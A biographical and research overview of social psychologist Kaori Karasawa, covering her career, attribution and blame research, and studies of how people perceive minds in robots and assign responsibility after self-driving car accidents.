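# Kaori Karasawa: a social psychologist's path from judging people to judging robots and AI

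## Education, university posts and public offices

Kaori Karasawa (唐沢かおり, also written 唐澤かおり) is a Japanese social psychologist who studies how people work out what others think, feel and intend, and how these conclusions lead them to blame, help or forgive. She joined the University of Tokyo in 2006, became a full professor in 2010 and is now an emeritus professor. Since April 2020 she has directed Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA), a national programme that funds research on the ethical, legal and social issues of new technology.

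Karasawa turned to machines late in her career. The University of Tokyo's *Papers*, a list of 130 of her articles, begins in 1988, and the first article with a robot in its title dates from 2017. But the questions she had been asking about people apply readily to machines. After a self-driving car crashes, people want to know whether its user or its maker is responsible for the damage. Someone who helps a robot may start to think of it as having feelings. The University of Tokyo reports that Karasawa extended a government-funded project on moral judgment to the minds that people perceive in AI, and that she worked with engineers on how people infer mental states in robots. Her research concerns what people see in a machine, and experiments on human judges cannot settle whether the machine has a mind.

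### The field and its terms

Social psychology is the empirical study of how people behave among other people, and of the mental processes and social and cultural structures behind that behaviour. Karasawa's department defined it in roughly this way in *社会心理学* ("Social Psychology"), a University of Tokyo description of the department's courses. One example of such behaviour is an employee criticising a plan over lunch but keeping quiet about it in the meeting. The department's staff regard the subject as more than a branch of psychology. In the university's 2024 guide for students, also titled *社会心理学*, they include brain processes, emotions, helping, aggression, group decisions and the formation of culture among the topics social psychologists study.

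Within this field, Karasawa studies social cognition, the mental processes by which people form impressions of others and explain their behaviour, as when a commuter sees a stranger snap at a station clerk and decides he is rude. In *唐沢かおり著『なぜ心を読みすぎるのか』*, a review of her 2017 book on how people read one another, Suzuki names person perception as her original speciality. In the University of Tokyo's *Naze Kokoro wo Yomisugirunoka*, a short notice for the same book, Karasawa uses "mind" broadly to cover a person's thoughts, intentions, emotions, attitudes and personality, and sets aside the stage mentalist's claim to expose hidden secrets.

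If the commuter then decides that the man snapped because he missed a train, she has made an attribution, a judgment of what caused an event or an action. Reisenzein (2014) traces this line of research to Fritz Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. Its core assumption is that ordinary people are psychologists of a kind, with their own theories of why others act as they do, and that scientists have to consider those theories to explain people's behaviour. In an example from the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, a student who can work out why she did poorly on a test can prepare differently for the next one. She will change her habits even if she has the reason wrong, so psychologists study such explanations whether or not they are correct.

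Much of Karasawa's work deals with responsibility attribution, psychologists' term for judging who should answer for an outcome. This judgment is a further step after finding the cause. If a toddler knocks over a vase, the toddler caused the breakage, but the family may well hold the adult who left it on the edge of the table responsible.

To study such judgments, researchers often use a vignette experiment, in which participants read different versions of a short story and the researcher compares their reactions. Half of a class might read that a fellow student missed a lecture because she was ill and wants to borrow notes, while the other half reads that she missed it to go to the beach. Everyone then rates how willing they would be to lend her their notes. Because the stories are otherwise identical, the researcher can attribute a reliable difference in the ratings to the reason for the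 absence. However, people may behave differently with a real classmate than they do when judging a case on paper. The method is easily adapted to study judgments about machines. According to the University of Tokyo, Karasawa and her co-author T. Tanibe presented a vignette experiment in November 2020 about job-hunters who receive advice from an AI.

### Training at UCLA and Kyoto

Karasawa received her PhD from the University of California in January 1992, according to her University of Tokyo profile. *Karasawa Kaori*, her entry at H-UTokyo Lab, a joint laboratory of the university and Hitachi, states that the degree was in social psychology from the Los Angeles campus (UCLA). Her faculty record at Tokyo also lists the later stage of the doctoral course at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Letters under 1992. The record lists a degree only for UCLA, so it is evidence of only one doctorate.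 It gives no starting date for either course.

She was working on attribution before she had the degree. Her earliest listed paper, in the *Japanese Journal of Psychology* in 1988, examined how attribution affects the way people remember others. That year she also wrote a chapter on social cognition for a Japanese handbook.

UCLA suited someone with these interests. Bernard Weiner had taught there since 1965, and his UCLA *Vita* lists several papers from around 1980 on how people's explanations of another person's trouble affect their emotions and their willingness to help, including one titled *May I Borrow Your Class Notes?* In 1992 J. H. Liu, Karasawa and Weiner published an article on how people infer the causes of positive and negative emotions.

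The record supports calling Weiner Karasawa's co-author, but it doesn't establish whether he supervised her doctorate. Neurotree's *Bernard Weiner, Ph.D*, a user-edited academic family tree, names 17 of his graduate students, and Karasawa is not among them. Her absence is only weak evidence that he didn't supervise her, because the tree must be missing many of his students. UCLA Alumni's *Bernard Weiner* (2015) puts the number of dissertations he chaired or co-chaired at 37.

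Weiner's influence on her is easier to document. In 1995 she published a Japanese review of the role of emotions in achievement motivation, based on his theory, and in 1999 she wrote the entry on him for a Japanese dictionary of psychology. Gail Zucker, who does appear among his students on Neurotree, wrote two studies of attitudes to abortion with Karasawa, one of which applied attribution theory to Japan. The University of Tokyo's list of Karasawa's books also includes Weiner's 2006 book, *Social Motivation, Justice, and the Moral Emotions*, next to another American title for which she is credited with three chapters. Since Weiner's book came out in Japanese, she very probably helped translate it.

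### From Nagoya to Tokyo

Karasawa started teaching in April 1992 at Nagoya Meitoku, a junior college. The University of Tokyo gives her rank there as "lecturer" in its Japanese account and "assistant professor" in its English one. In April 1995 she became an associate professor in the faculty of information and social sciences at Nihon Fukushi University. *Fukushi* means welfare, and some of what she published there fits the name, including a 1997 article on reactions to sex discrimination in recruitment and a 1998 article on problems between people in the care of the elderly. She continued to study care for another decade, examining why families hold back from using care services, how often family caregivers become depressed, and what makes relatives willing to continue providing care.

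Nagoya University hired her in June 1999, again as an associate professor, first in its School of Informatics and Sciences and from April 2001 in its Graduate School of Environmental Studies. For her last eighteen months there, from April 2005 to September 2006, she also advised the university's president, according to the University of Tokyo's list of her posts. The environmental school influenced her publications too. In 2005 she and four colleagues published a study of how residents came to accept a demanding recycling rule, which tested fairness and benefit to society as explanations. In her later surveys on self-driving cars, she again studied what makes people go along with a change that somebody else has designed for them.

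She came to the University of Tokyo in October 2006 as an associate professor of social psychology in the Graduate School of Humanities and Sociology, and became a professor in August 2010. Philosophy became a visible part of her work there. In 2012 she published *Social Psychology Meets Philosophy of Sciences* with Kazuhisa Todayama, who is now an adviser to the RInCA programme. In 2013 the two published articles on how writers explained radiation to the public after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. She also joined large international teams in experimental philosophy, which studies how ordinary people answer philosophers' puzzles.

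In her assessment for the faculty report, Karasawa wrote that many of the results from these years came from joint research with graduate students, and that she regarded training successors as part of the job. The 2017 robot study, for instance, has Tanibe as its first author.

### Offices in the university, learned societies and government

Karasawa chaired the Department of Social Psychology from April 2011 to March 2013 and was vice dean from April 2013 to March 2015. She joined the university's Administrative Council in April 2017.

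She was president of the Japanese Group Dynamics Association, a society for the study of behaviour in groups, for the same two years that she was vice dean. From 2007 to 2015 she was an associate editor of the *Japanese Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. In May 2020 she became president of the Japanese Society of Social Psychology, after several terms on its board. The University of Tokyo gives no end date for that presidency, but this is weak evidence that she still holds it, because the latest news on the university's site for her laboratory is from August 2022. She has also been a director of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science since 2017, and took a similar post in a second philosophy of science society in 2020.

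In 2020 Karasawa became an associate member (*renkei kaiin*) of the humanities and social sciences section of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scholars and advises its government. That year she also joined the council's committee on automated driving, which covers both the introduction of the cars and the design of a society around new forms of transport. In December 2021 she spoke about ethical, legal and social issues at a public forum the council held on automated driving. By then she was also on a committee on mobility and society at Japan's Society of Automotive Engineers.

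Some of her other public posts have no connection with technology. She joined the Tokyo metropolitan fire prevention council in 2020, having published in 2010 on disaster education for schoolchildren and in 2018 on how two Japanese communities prepared for disasters. From November 2021 she was an expert member of the government council that examines plans for new universities. She has also been a researcher at the centre where working academics advise the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a major public funder.

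Her post at the Japan Science and Technology Agency is the appointment most relevant to AI. As programme supervisor there, she heads RInCA's management group. Its advisers include professors of law and philosophy, a practising lawyer and a director from Japan Tobacco's research arm.

### Present position and namesakes

By August 2026 the Japan Science and Technology Agency listed Karasawa as an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo and a senior research fellow in its Graduate School of Engineering. She had spent two decades in the humanities and had already collaborated with engineers for years. Older entries in the University of Tokyo's staff directory (*KARASAWA Kaori*) and on the H-UTokyo Lab's site still list her as a professor in the humanities, with judgments of organisational responsibility as her research theme. The agency gives no date for her retirement, and the university's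 profiles of her do not mention it.

Minoru Karasawa (唐沢穣), another social psychologist, gave the retirement lecture of 3 March 2024 whose slides appear in Nagoya University's *集団・文化・規範* (2024) ("Groups, Culture, Norms"). His career is easy to confuse with Kaori Karasawa's because he was at UCLA from 1986 to 1991, worked at Nagoya, and has also written on morality. His *社会心理学における道徳判断研究の現状* (2013) surveyed the state of research on moral judgment in social psychology. The two have also published together, including a 2001 textbook on social cognition and a 2004 experiment on how groups react to a threat to their identity.

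Mayumi Karasawa (唐澤真弓), at Tokyo Woman's Christian University, is a third psychologist named Karasawa. She specializes in culture and the self, according to *唐澤 真弓*, her entry in KAKEN, the database of Japanese public research grants. A citation to "M. Karasawa" can mean either Minoru or Mayumi, while Kaori Karasawa signs her English papers "K. Karasawa".

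## Research on how people judge one another

### From a cause to sympathy or anger

Much of Karasawa's early work started from Weiner's attribution theory, which describes how people decide whether to help someone based on the cause of that person's trouble. Suppose a woman asks her flatmate to lend her this month's rent. If the woman lost three weeks' pay because she was in hospital, the flatmate will probably conclude that she couldn't have prevented it and isn't responsible, feel sorry for her, and lend her the money. If she lost her pay at a casino, the flatmate is more likely to hold her responsible, get angry and refuse. According to Weiner, thoughts about the cause produce an emotion, and that emotion moves people to help or refuse.

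Weiner sorts causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they are likely to last, and whether anyone could have controlled them. A flatmate who thinks the gambling is a habit will expect another request next month, but her anger depends mostly on whether she thinks the woman could have stopped.

The flatmate might not hold the woman responsible even if she controlled the cause of the shortage. If she sent the rent money to her brother for an urgent operation, she caused the shortage on purpose, but the flatmate may well excuse her because she had a good reason.

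*Attributions of HIV onset controllability* tested Weiner's chain by surveying 399 psychology undergraduates about a person with HIV. The students' attributions, emotions and willingness to help varied with how much control the person had over becoming infected. They also varied with the person's sexual orientation, a factor outside Weiner's chain, which starts from the cause. The students only reported what they intended to do and didn't have to act on it.

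Psychologists distinguish responsibility for causing a problem (onset responsibility) from responsibility for solving it (offset responsibility). People may think that a gambler brought her debts on herself but can't escape them without a counsellor. A man whose employer cheated him out of a month's pay didn't cause his problem, but friends who know he has savings may expect him to solve it himself. In an article that the University of Tokyo dates to 1992, Karasawa examined how both kinds of responsibility affect people's emotions and their judgments about helping. The distinction matters to anyone who needs help because they can often change how they respond to a problem, even though they can't change how it began.

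She later applied these questions to public policy. In 2010, she studied with Ohtaka and Takeuchi what makes people favour state support for unemployed middle-aged and older people. Ohtaka led another study that year on income, bias in judging responsibility, and attitudes to social security. Hashimoto led a 2012 study of policies against income inequality, which examined how people's views of opportunity and social class affect whom they hold responsible. A voter who believes that everyone had the same chances has more reason to blame the poor for their poverty.

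### Reactions to anger, depression and apologies

Karasawa also studied how people react to the emotions of someone in trouble. In two studies published in *Cognition and Emotion* in 2003, participants read about a schoolmate who had a bad experience and then expressed either anger or depression. They reported how they saw the situation, what they felt, and whether they would support or reject the schoolmate. Participants reacted more negatively to anger than to depression only when they disliked the schoolmate.

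Karasawa then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for checking whether data fit a proposed set of causal paths. In her model, liking or disliking the schoolmate changed how distressing the event seemed, which in turn changed the participant's sympathy, blame and willingness to help. For example, a flatmate who already dislikes the woman might decide that three weeks in hospital can't have been so bad. So the bias can enter before Weiner's chain starts, when people are working out what happened. However, because participants rated everything after one story, a good statistical fit can't rule out that they felt sympathy first and judged the event afterwards.

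Someone who apologises usually accepts responsibility, which by Weiner's theory should make the other person angrier. In *Victim and Observer Asymmetries in Their Reactions to an Apology*, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2011) gave 136 undergraduates vignettes to test whether victims and observers react differently to different types of apology. They also tested whether apologies lead to forgiveness by changing how responsible the wrongdoer seems or by creating empathy for the wrongdoer. If empathy can lead to forgiveness, a wrongdoer could accept full responsibility and still benefit from apologising.

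### Stereotypes and prejudice against older people

In the 2003 studies, each participant's attitude was toward one particular schoolmate. Stereotypes, which are beliefs about what members of a group are like, can affect how people judge someone they have never met. Psychologists distinguish between activating a stereotype, which means that it comes to mind, and applying it. A patient who meets a female surgeon may briefly take her for a nurse (activation) and then either correct himself or ask her when the doctor is coming (application). Karasawa discussed how far people can control each step in a 2007 article of her own.

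She studied stereotype activation mainly with A. Nodera, the first author of their joint papers. In 2005 they reported that punishment inhibited stereotype activation, which suggests that activation can be at least partly controlled. Outside a laboratory, though, people are rarely punished for their thoughts, and someone who stops thinking in stereotypes for fear of a penalty may start again when the penalty is removed.

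In 2007 Nodera, Karasawa and two colleagues studied what helps activate gender-role stereotypes. They drew on terror management theory, according to which people cling more firmly to their culture's values when they think about their own death. Those values include ideas about what men and women should do, so the theory implies that thoughts of death should bring these ideas to mind more readily.

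Trying to suppress a stereotype is another possible remedy. In Karasawa's group, Tado'oka led a 2018 study of how suppression affects negative thoughts about food. An earlier conference talk by the same group, which the University of Tokyo lists under 2016, was about food from Fukushima, whose farmers had suffered from rumours after the nuclear disaster.

The work on older people takes a more direct approach, based on Becca Levy's stereotype embodiment theory. According to the theory, people absorb beliefs about old age throughout their lives and eventually apply them to themselves, which harms their mental and physical functioning. Most young people who are prejudiced against the old will eventually join that group, unlike most people who are prejudiced against another race or sex. *Decreasing anti-elderly discriminatory attitudes* (Shimizu, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2022) tested an intervention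 based on this difference. Participants read about Levy's theory and the evidence for it, which reduced their negative attitudes to older people. Yuho Shimizu was the first author.

The text is cheap and easy to distribute, but readers whose attitudes improve may still not treat older people more fairly at work or in a hospital. Its appeal to the reader's own future also doesn't apply to most other prejudices, and might even make them worse. Shimizu (2025), in *Evaluating the Spillover Effects of an Ageism Reduction Intervention*, set out to test whether readers take the message as permission to be biased against groups they are unlikely to join.

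### Reading minds as a way of judging people

In her 2017 book *なぜ心を読みすぎるのか* ("Why Do We Read Too Much into Minds?"; English title *Reading Other Minds*), Karasawa argues that perceiving a person also involves judging them morally, based on what we take their motives and feelings to be. Psychologists had traditionally treated person perception as a way to understand, predict and control other people's behaviour. Suzuki explains in his review that Karasawa adds to this account people's interest in evaluating others and their worry about how others evaluate them. He compares the book to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, updated with social psychology but without Smith's impartial spectator.

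In her summary for the University of Tokyo, Karasawa gives the example of a man who helps someone. Onlookers see only what he does and have to infer why. If they think he acted from kindness, they will praise him, feel comfortable around him and expect him to be kind to them too. If they think he wanted to ingratiate himself or put the other person in his debt, they will decide he is dishonest and keep their distance. They may also disapprove of the help itself, although it benefited someone.

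Three reviewers discussed the book in the same journal issue in 2018, and all of them doubted how it connects psychology to morality. Satoshi Kodama, a utilitarian ethicist, quotes Karasawa's broad definition of "moral", which covers any everyday judgment of good and bad or right and wrong that people make by some norm, including some that others would call manners. He accepts this breadth but objects that she seems to treat every evaluation of a person as a moral one. Someone can think highly of a pop idol, or call a colleague useful, without making a moral judgment. Suzuki adds that a person choosing companions for her own benefit needs people who suit her, not necessarily good people, and may even prefer people who aren't good if she has something to hide. This seems right, and it narrows Karasawa's claim. Her example of the helpful man shows that people evaluate one another by inferred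 motives, but she needs a further argument to explain when such an evaluation becomes moral.

Kodama also thinks Karasawa ties morality too closely to motive. He cites John Stuart Mill, for whom a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing whether he acts from duty or for a reward. Karasawa could reasonably reply that her book is about how people judge persons, and that Mill grants, in the passage Kodama quotes, that motive makes a great difference to the worth of the person who acts. Kodama himself notes that she distinguishes "breaking a promise is bad" from "you are bad for breaking it".

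The sharpest disagreement was over correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and to underrate the situation. Karasawa argues in the book that the existence of this bias doesn't mean people should correct it. They can't tell how far a given judgment is biased, so they don't know how much to adjust it, and quick judgments help them cope with a complicated social world. Kazuya Ibo, who studies free will and moral responsibility, replied that blame harms people and is acceptable only if they deserve it. Blaming someone more because of a bias is therefore unjust, and he compares it to a wrongful conviction. He was thinking especially of Japan's lay judges, citizens who sit on criminal trials. They could work from a list of the circumstances that people tend to overlook, which would make their verdicts more reliable even if nobody could measure the bias exactly.

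Ibo also questioned one of the studies that Karasawa describes. Participants read about a footballer who deliberately trips an opponent, either because the opponent provoked him or because the opponent was too good a player. They did not put less weight on the footballer's own character and attitudes in either case. Reeder, whose model Karasawa discusses, concludes that people make such allowances only for unintentional acts. Ibo suspects that the result would change if a powerful coach had ordered the foul and the player felt unable to refuse.

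Karasawa (2018) answered that she had never meant that biases need no correction, and that if readers took this as her main message, her writing was mainly at fault. She agreed that some biases do need correcting, and named stereotypes, which researchers have worked hard to find ways to avoid, and judgments in court. But she would not call human thinking simply defective, because judgments can be reasonable without being logically consistent. Her own record supports her answer. By the time of the exchange, her group had already studied lay judges. Shiraiwa led a 2013 study on how statements by crime victims affect sentencing, and Watamura led one in 2014 on how improper information affects the punishments lay judges choose. By 2022 the group had also tested an intervention against one prejudice. Still, Ibo's argument about blame remains strong where the stakes are high, and Karasawa gives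 no rule for deciding which biases to leave alone.

The book also covers dehumanisation, or denying that someone is fully human. Karasawa distinguishes between treating people as objects, by denying that they feel and want things, and treating them as animals, by denying that they have the self-control and reason that set humans apart. Kodama doubts that the two are always separate, since insults to women often use the names of animals. Suzuki points out a puzzle that Karasawa noticed herself but that the book doesn't explain. People see both children and members of rival groups as lacking adult reason, but they protect the children and are more willing to harm the rivals.

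The Japanese Society of Social Psychology gave Karasawa its publication prize in August 2018, according to the University of Tokyo, presumably for this book.

### Work with philosophers

Karasawa's interest in philosophy began with the methods of her own field. In 2012 she published *心と社会を科学する* (roughly, "A Science of Mind and Society") with Todayama, as first-named author, and gave talks on folk psychology, the everyday theory by which people explain behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions. Social psychologists study this theory but also use its terms in their own explanations. If the everyday notion of an intention is confused, an experiment on how people judge intentions may be confused too. From 2012 she held a government research grant to work out how social psychology and folk psychology should relate.

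Free will is a notion of this kind, and it bears directly on blame. In Weiner's theory, people escape blame for what they couldn't control, so someone who doubts free will might excuse everyone. Takumi Watanabe led most of the group's studies on this. In 2015 he, Sakurai and Karasawa reported that disbelief in free will led people to assign less responsibility for a third person's crime. They published this in conference proceedings, so it is weaker evidence than a replicated journal study. Watanabe also led the adaptation of two questionnaires on free will and determinism for use in Japan. In 2017 Fukumoto led a study of whether such beliefs affect aggression.

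If belief in free will affects how much people blame one another, then how they define free will has practical consequences. Karasawa and Todayama approached this question through conceptual engineering, in which philosophers try to improve a concept as well as describe it. In 2016 Karasawa gave a conference talk titled "Engineering the concept of free will (or the belief in free will?)". The question in brackets is fair, because changing what people mean by free will is different from persuading them that they have it. Todayama and Karasawa edited a book on conceptual engineering in 2019.

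She also joined philosophers in testing whether people in different countries share the same intuitions about knowledge. A Gettier case is a story in which someone has good reason for a true belief but is right only by luck. For example, a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers think she doesn't know the time. If people elsewhere disagreed, philosophers could hardly treat their own reaction as a fact about knowledge in general. Edouard Machery led the study, *Gettier across cultures* (2015), with Karasawa and Hashimoto among its nine authors. Participants in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended to share the philosophers' view. This counts against the suspicion that only Western philosophers have the intuition, though it doesn't show that the intuition is correct.

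In 2017 Machery led a larger follow-up with 46 authors, and Karasawa headed the Japanese part of the international team. Members of the same network returned to the topic of blame in 2019, when Hannikainen led a cross-cultural survey, co-authored by Karasawa, on when people think determinism undermines moral responsibility.

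## Seeing a mind in a robot and assigning blame for AI

### From minds in people to minds in machines

People judging a robot have to decide whether it has a mind before they can work out what is in it. In Karasawa's studies of how people judge one another, everyone took it for granted that the other person had a mind.

Her move from one problem to the other appears in her entries in the University of Tokyo's two-yearly staff reports. In the report for 2014 and 2015, her first research theme is "Mind reading and moral judgments". She adds that a project has begun to extend this work to groups, robots and AI, to test how valid and widely applicable the earlier findings are. She doesn't explain the choice further, so the rest of this account is reconstructed from the talks, papers and grants in these reports.

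Karasawa's work on groups may have led to her work on robots. In 2015 she won a grant to study whether it makes sense to credit a group with a mind. Customers can be angry with a company for deceiving them even if they couldn't say whose intention it was, and people who get angry with a machine are in a similar position. Robots were one of several borderline cases she studied. The University of Tokyo's list for 2018 and 2019 includes an article on how people attribute minds to groups and their members, and another on whether news of a forensic autopsy makes people see the dead as less human.

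Tetsushi Tanibe, then a student in Karasawa's department, is the first author of the main studies of machines. In October 2015, he, Hashimoto and Karasawa gave a talk on the minds people perceive in inanimate things. According to the University of Tokyo, he and Karasawa spoke about self-driving cars and responsibility at a conference in South Korea in August 2016. Karasawa gave her own talk on how people perceive subjective states in a robot at a workshop on morality and robots in November 2018. She had renamed her first theme "mind perception and moral judgment" by the time of the University of Tokyo's report for 2020 and 2021.

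### Mind perception and dyadic completion

Mind perception means seeing an entity as having mental capacities, whether or not it has them. A child who apologises to a teddy bear for dropping it perceives a mind in the bear. In *人工知能による判断の自動化と道徳的問題* ("The Automation of Judgment by AI and Moral Problems"), Tanibe (2022) describes a 2007 survey in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people perceive minds along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). People see a baby as having a lot of experience but little agency, God as having a lot of agency but little experience, and a robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

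The more experience people saw in an entity, the more they treated it as a moral patient, something that can be wronged or benefited, like a dog that a man kicks. The more agency they saw, the more they treated it as a moral agent, something that can be held responsible, like the man who kicks the dog.

According to the hypothesis of dyadic completion, people expect every moral act to have an agent, who acts, and a patient, who is acted on. If the patient seems to have no mind, they attribute a mind to it. Adrian Ward and colleagues tested this in 2013 with stories about a robot, a person in a persistent vegetative state and a dead person. Participants who read that someone had intentionally harmed one of these victims thought the victim more capable of feeling pain than other participants did.

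### The broken housework robot

Helping is a moral act too, so if the hypothesis is right, kindness should have a similar effect to cruelty. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with a vignette about HK-12, a humanlike robot that cleans, does the washing and plays with children in a relative's home. One day the housework isn't done, and "you" find the robot moving its arms aimlessly. In one version you repair it with a screwdriver, and in another you only move it to the next room. In the other two versions, you watch the relative repair or move it.

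The researchers and five undergraduate assistants sent the survey to people they knew. The final sample of 129 people, with a median age of 20, rated how capable the robot was of 18 things, such as feeling pain and making plans. Since the story was about help, the researchers chose the capacity to feel pleasure as their main measure.

Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves rated its capacity for pleasure higher than those who imagined moving it (p = .004). When the relative repaired or moved the robot instead, the ratings did not detectably differ (p = .872).

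The participants' attitudes to the robot mostly followed the same pattern. Those who imagined repairing it agreed more with statements about its moral rights, such as that people should protect it from harm (p = .039), and were more reluctant to throw it away while it still worked (p = .031). Neither difference was significant among observers. The published statistics imply that observers of a repair were, if anything, slightly less reluctant to throw the robot away than observers of a move.

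Repairing the robot did not affect how reluctant people were to hit it with a bat. Average reluctance was above five out of six in every condition, so there was little room for it to rise.

Tanibe and colleagues mistakenly write that they excluded 31 of the 186 people who opened the survey. The exclusions they list add up to 57, which is the number needed to leave their sample of 129. Most likely, 26 people never finished and another 31 finished but failed a check, for example by misremembering the story. If so, the mistake doesn't affect the analysis, though about a fifth of the people who finished the survey failed a check.

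### How far the experiment supports dyadic completion

The main result depends on a single question about pleasure. When Tanibe and colleagues averaged all the items on experience, the effect of imagining a repair was only marginal (p = .087, where psychologists usually require a value below .05). The evidence that it matters who repairs the robot is also uneven. The difference between repairers was significant for pleasure (p = .035) and for throwing the robot away (p = .010), but not for moral rights (p = .071).

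The wording of the vignettes allows another explanation. In the repair versions, the person also "worried about" the robot, but in the versions where they move it, they don't. A participant who reads "you worried about HK-12" is told that she cares about the robot, and this may have raised her ratings more than the repair did. The repaired robot also presumably works again, while the other is still broken, and a working robot may seem more capable in general. That difference can't fully explain the result, because the robot was also repaired when the relative did it. The same objection doesn't rule out the worry, because only participants in the "you" version read that they themselves had worried. A version with the repair but no worry would separate their effects.

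Tanibe and colleagues argue that helping the robot leads people to conclude that it can feel pleasure, and that they therefore grant it more rights. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, fitted this account. But the researchers measured perceived pleasure without manipulating it, so, as in Karasawa's 2003 schoolmate studies, the judgments may have come in a different order.

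The lack of an effect on observers is hard to explain by dyadic completion, since a good deed has an agent and a patient whoever performs it. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that a short text about a pleasant event may not be vivid enough to make an observer think about the helper's intentions. The experiment also had only about 30 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on observers.

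Later work on harm makes this more plausible. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated Ward's robot study with 429 people and then with 677. Participants read about a robot called George whose caretaker either oils its circuits or stabs its sensors with a scalpel. All of them were observers. Harm made them see George as more capable of pain, but the effect was small, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation in the ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Telling participants that George could detect and show emotions had a much larger effect, accounting for about 8% and 14%.

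Wieringa and colleagues also found that harm didn't raise the overall mind people saw in George. Participants who thought George could feel pain credited it with more mind overall, but once the researchers accounted for perceived pain, harm lowered the ratings of mind. They suggest that people may deny a victim's mind to justify what happened to it, as some people do with the animals they eat. Average pain ratings were below the midpoint of the scale in every condition, so most participants were less sure that George felt nothing, but not convinced that it suffered.

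People seem to see even less feeling in the AI systems they know. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2025) asked 975 participants to rate 26 entities, including some AI systems. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, and opinions may have changed.

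Karasawa's own project on the "feeling mind", which ran from April 2020 to March 2024 and included philosophers, had a similar result. According to KAKEN, participants attributed so little experience to AI that the team thought researchers should first establish when people anthropomorphise it at all, that is, attribute human mental qualities to it. This qualifies the 2017 experiment, whose robot was humanlike, played with children and was "a precious being" to its owner. People may need cues like these before they see feelings in a machine.

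Nobody in the 2017 experiment met a robot, and neither did participants in Tanibe's next project. His surveys used photographs and written scenarios. He held a fellowship from 2018 to 2020 to study how robots get people to help them. According to KAKEN's project summary, he prioritized improving his survey questions and checking earlier results, and did not complete all the experiments he had planned.

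### Blaming the car or its maker

Blame depends more on agency than on experience. People see some agency in robots, so the 2007 survey suggests that they should hold robots somewhat responsible for what they do. Tanibe reviews experiments that tested this directly, including one in which a robot misjudged participants' performance and cut their reward. People held such machines partly responsible, and more responsible than a vending machine, but average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale.

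It is also hard to know what participants mean when they call a machine responsible. A person can pay damages or go to prison, but nobody knows how an AI could be held accountable for a death. In *自動運転による事故と責任* ("Accidents Caused by Automated Driving, and Responsibility"), Tanibe and Karasawa (2017) therefore asked about punishment too. They recruited 51 people on a university campus to read about Mr U, an office worker who commutes in a car controlled entirely by AI. A woman starts to cross at a junction with poor visibility, and the car is slow to brake. Mr U notices her at almost the same moment as the emergency brake comes on, but the car hits and kills her.

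Participants rated how responsible the AI, the manufacturer and the user were, and how strongly they supported four penalties. The table shows the link between each responsibility rating and each penalty, after adjusting for the other ratings and the participant's tendency to anthropomorphise. Zero means no link, and larger numbers mean a stronger one.

| Penalty | AI responsible | Maker responsible | User responsible |
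|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the car from use | −.05 | .37 | .06 |
| Stop sales of the model | −.07 | .51 | −.06 |
| Maker compensates the victim | −.01 | .58 | −.16 |
| User compensates the victim | .04 | .11 | .70 |

Only the four largest numbers are statistically significant. Responsibility assigned to the AI did not predict any of the penalties, not even the ban on the car, which Tanibe and Karasawa had included as a way to punish the AI. Responsibility assigned to the maker did predict the ban. The researchers conclude that participants who called the AI responsible were really judging the company behind it.

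That is a reasonable reading, but 51 people are too few to rule out a modest effect of blaming the AI. Tanibe and Karasawa also acknowledge that participants may have seen the ban as punishing the maker. If so, participants had no way to punish the AI in the survey, and the responsibility they assigned to it was unlikely to predict anything.

The survey also tested whether people who tend to see minds in objects blame AI differently. Among those with a weak tendency, the more they thought the AI had caused the accident, the more responsible they held both the AI and the maker, as people might with any faulty product. Those with a strong tendency rated the maker's responsibility at about three to four out of five even if they didn't think the AI was the cause. Tanibe and Karasawa suggest that this group may have blamed the company for selling something it couldn't control. If that is right,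 persuading the public that its cars think for themselves would do little to reduce the blame a company receives.

### Responsibility for causing the accident and for solving it

Tanibe and Karasawa (2021), in *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident*, used another vignette about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. Participants who thought the AI had caused the accident were also more likely to think that the maker and the user had caused it. The link was stronger for the maker (.60) than for the user (.25). If people saw the AI as an independent agent, blaming it should instead have excused the humans, much as blaming one driver for a collision tends to excuse the other. Participants who saw mental capacities such as intention in autonomous machines also attributed more of the cause to the maker.

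Tanibe and Karasawa then separated responsibility for the problem (whose fault it was) from responsibility for the solution (whose duty it was to deal with it). Participants who thought the AI had caused the accident held the maker more responsible for both. Once the analysis controlled for how far they thought the maker had caused the accident, the link with fault became negligible (.10), while the link with the duty to solve the problem shrank but remained significant (.21). So some participants apparently expected the maker to put things right because its AI had failed, and not only because of anything they thought the maker itself had done.

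Tanibe and Karasawa summarise this by writing that people thought the maker responsible for solving the problem but not for causing it. Participants did not clear the maker of fault, however, and those who thought it had caused the accident also held it responsible for the accident. The finding is only that participants saw the maker's duty to solve the problem as extending further than its fault.

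The division closely resembles the one between onset and offset responsibility, which Karasawa had studied in 1992. Tanibe's 2022 article doesn't mention that work, so the connection is an inference, but a fairly safe one because Karasawa is a co-author. But in the research on helping, people considered whether someone in trouble should get out of it alone, whereas here they consider what a company owes to others. Even if a manufacturer proves in court that its engineers made no mistake, the public may still expect it to pay the family and fix the software.

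### The person in the car

Under Weiner's theory, people should excuse Mr U because he never touched the controls. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) tested whether lack of control protects the occupants of driverless cars from blame. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants in total, they compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants in both China and South Korea held the occupants of both kinds of driverless car more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger.

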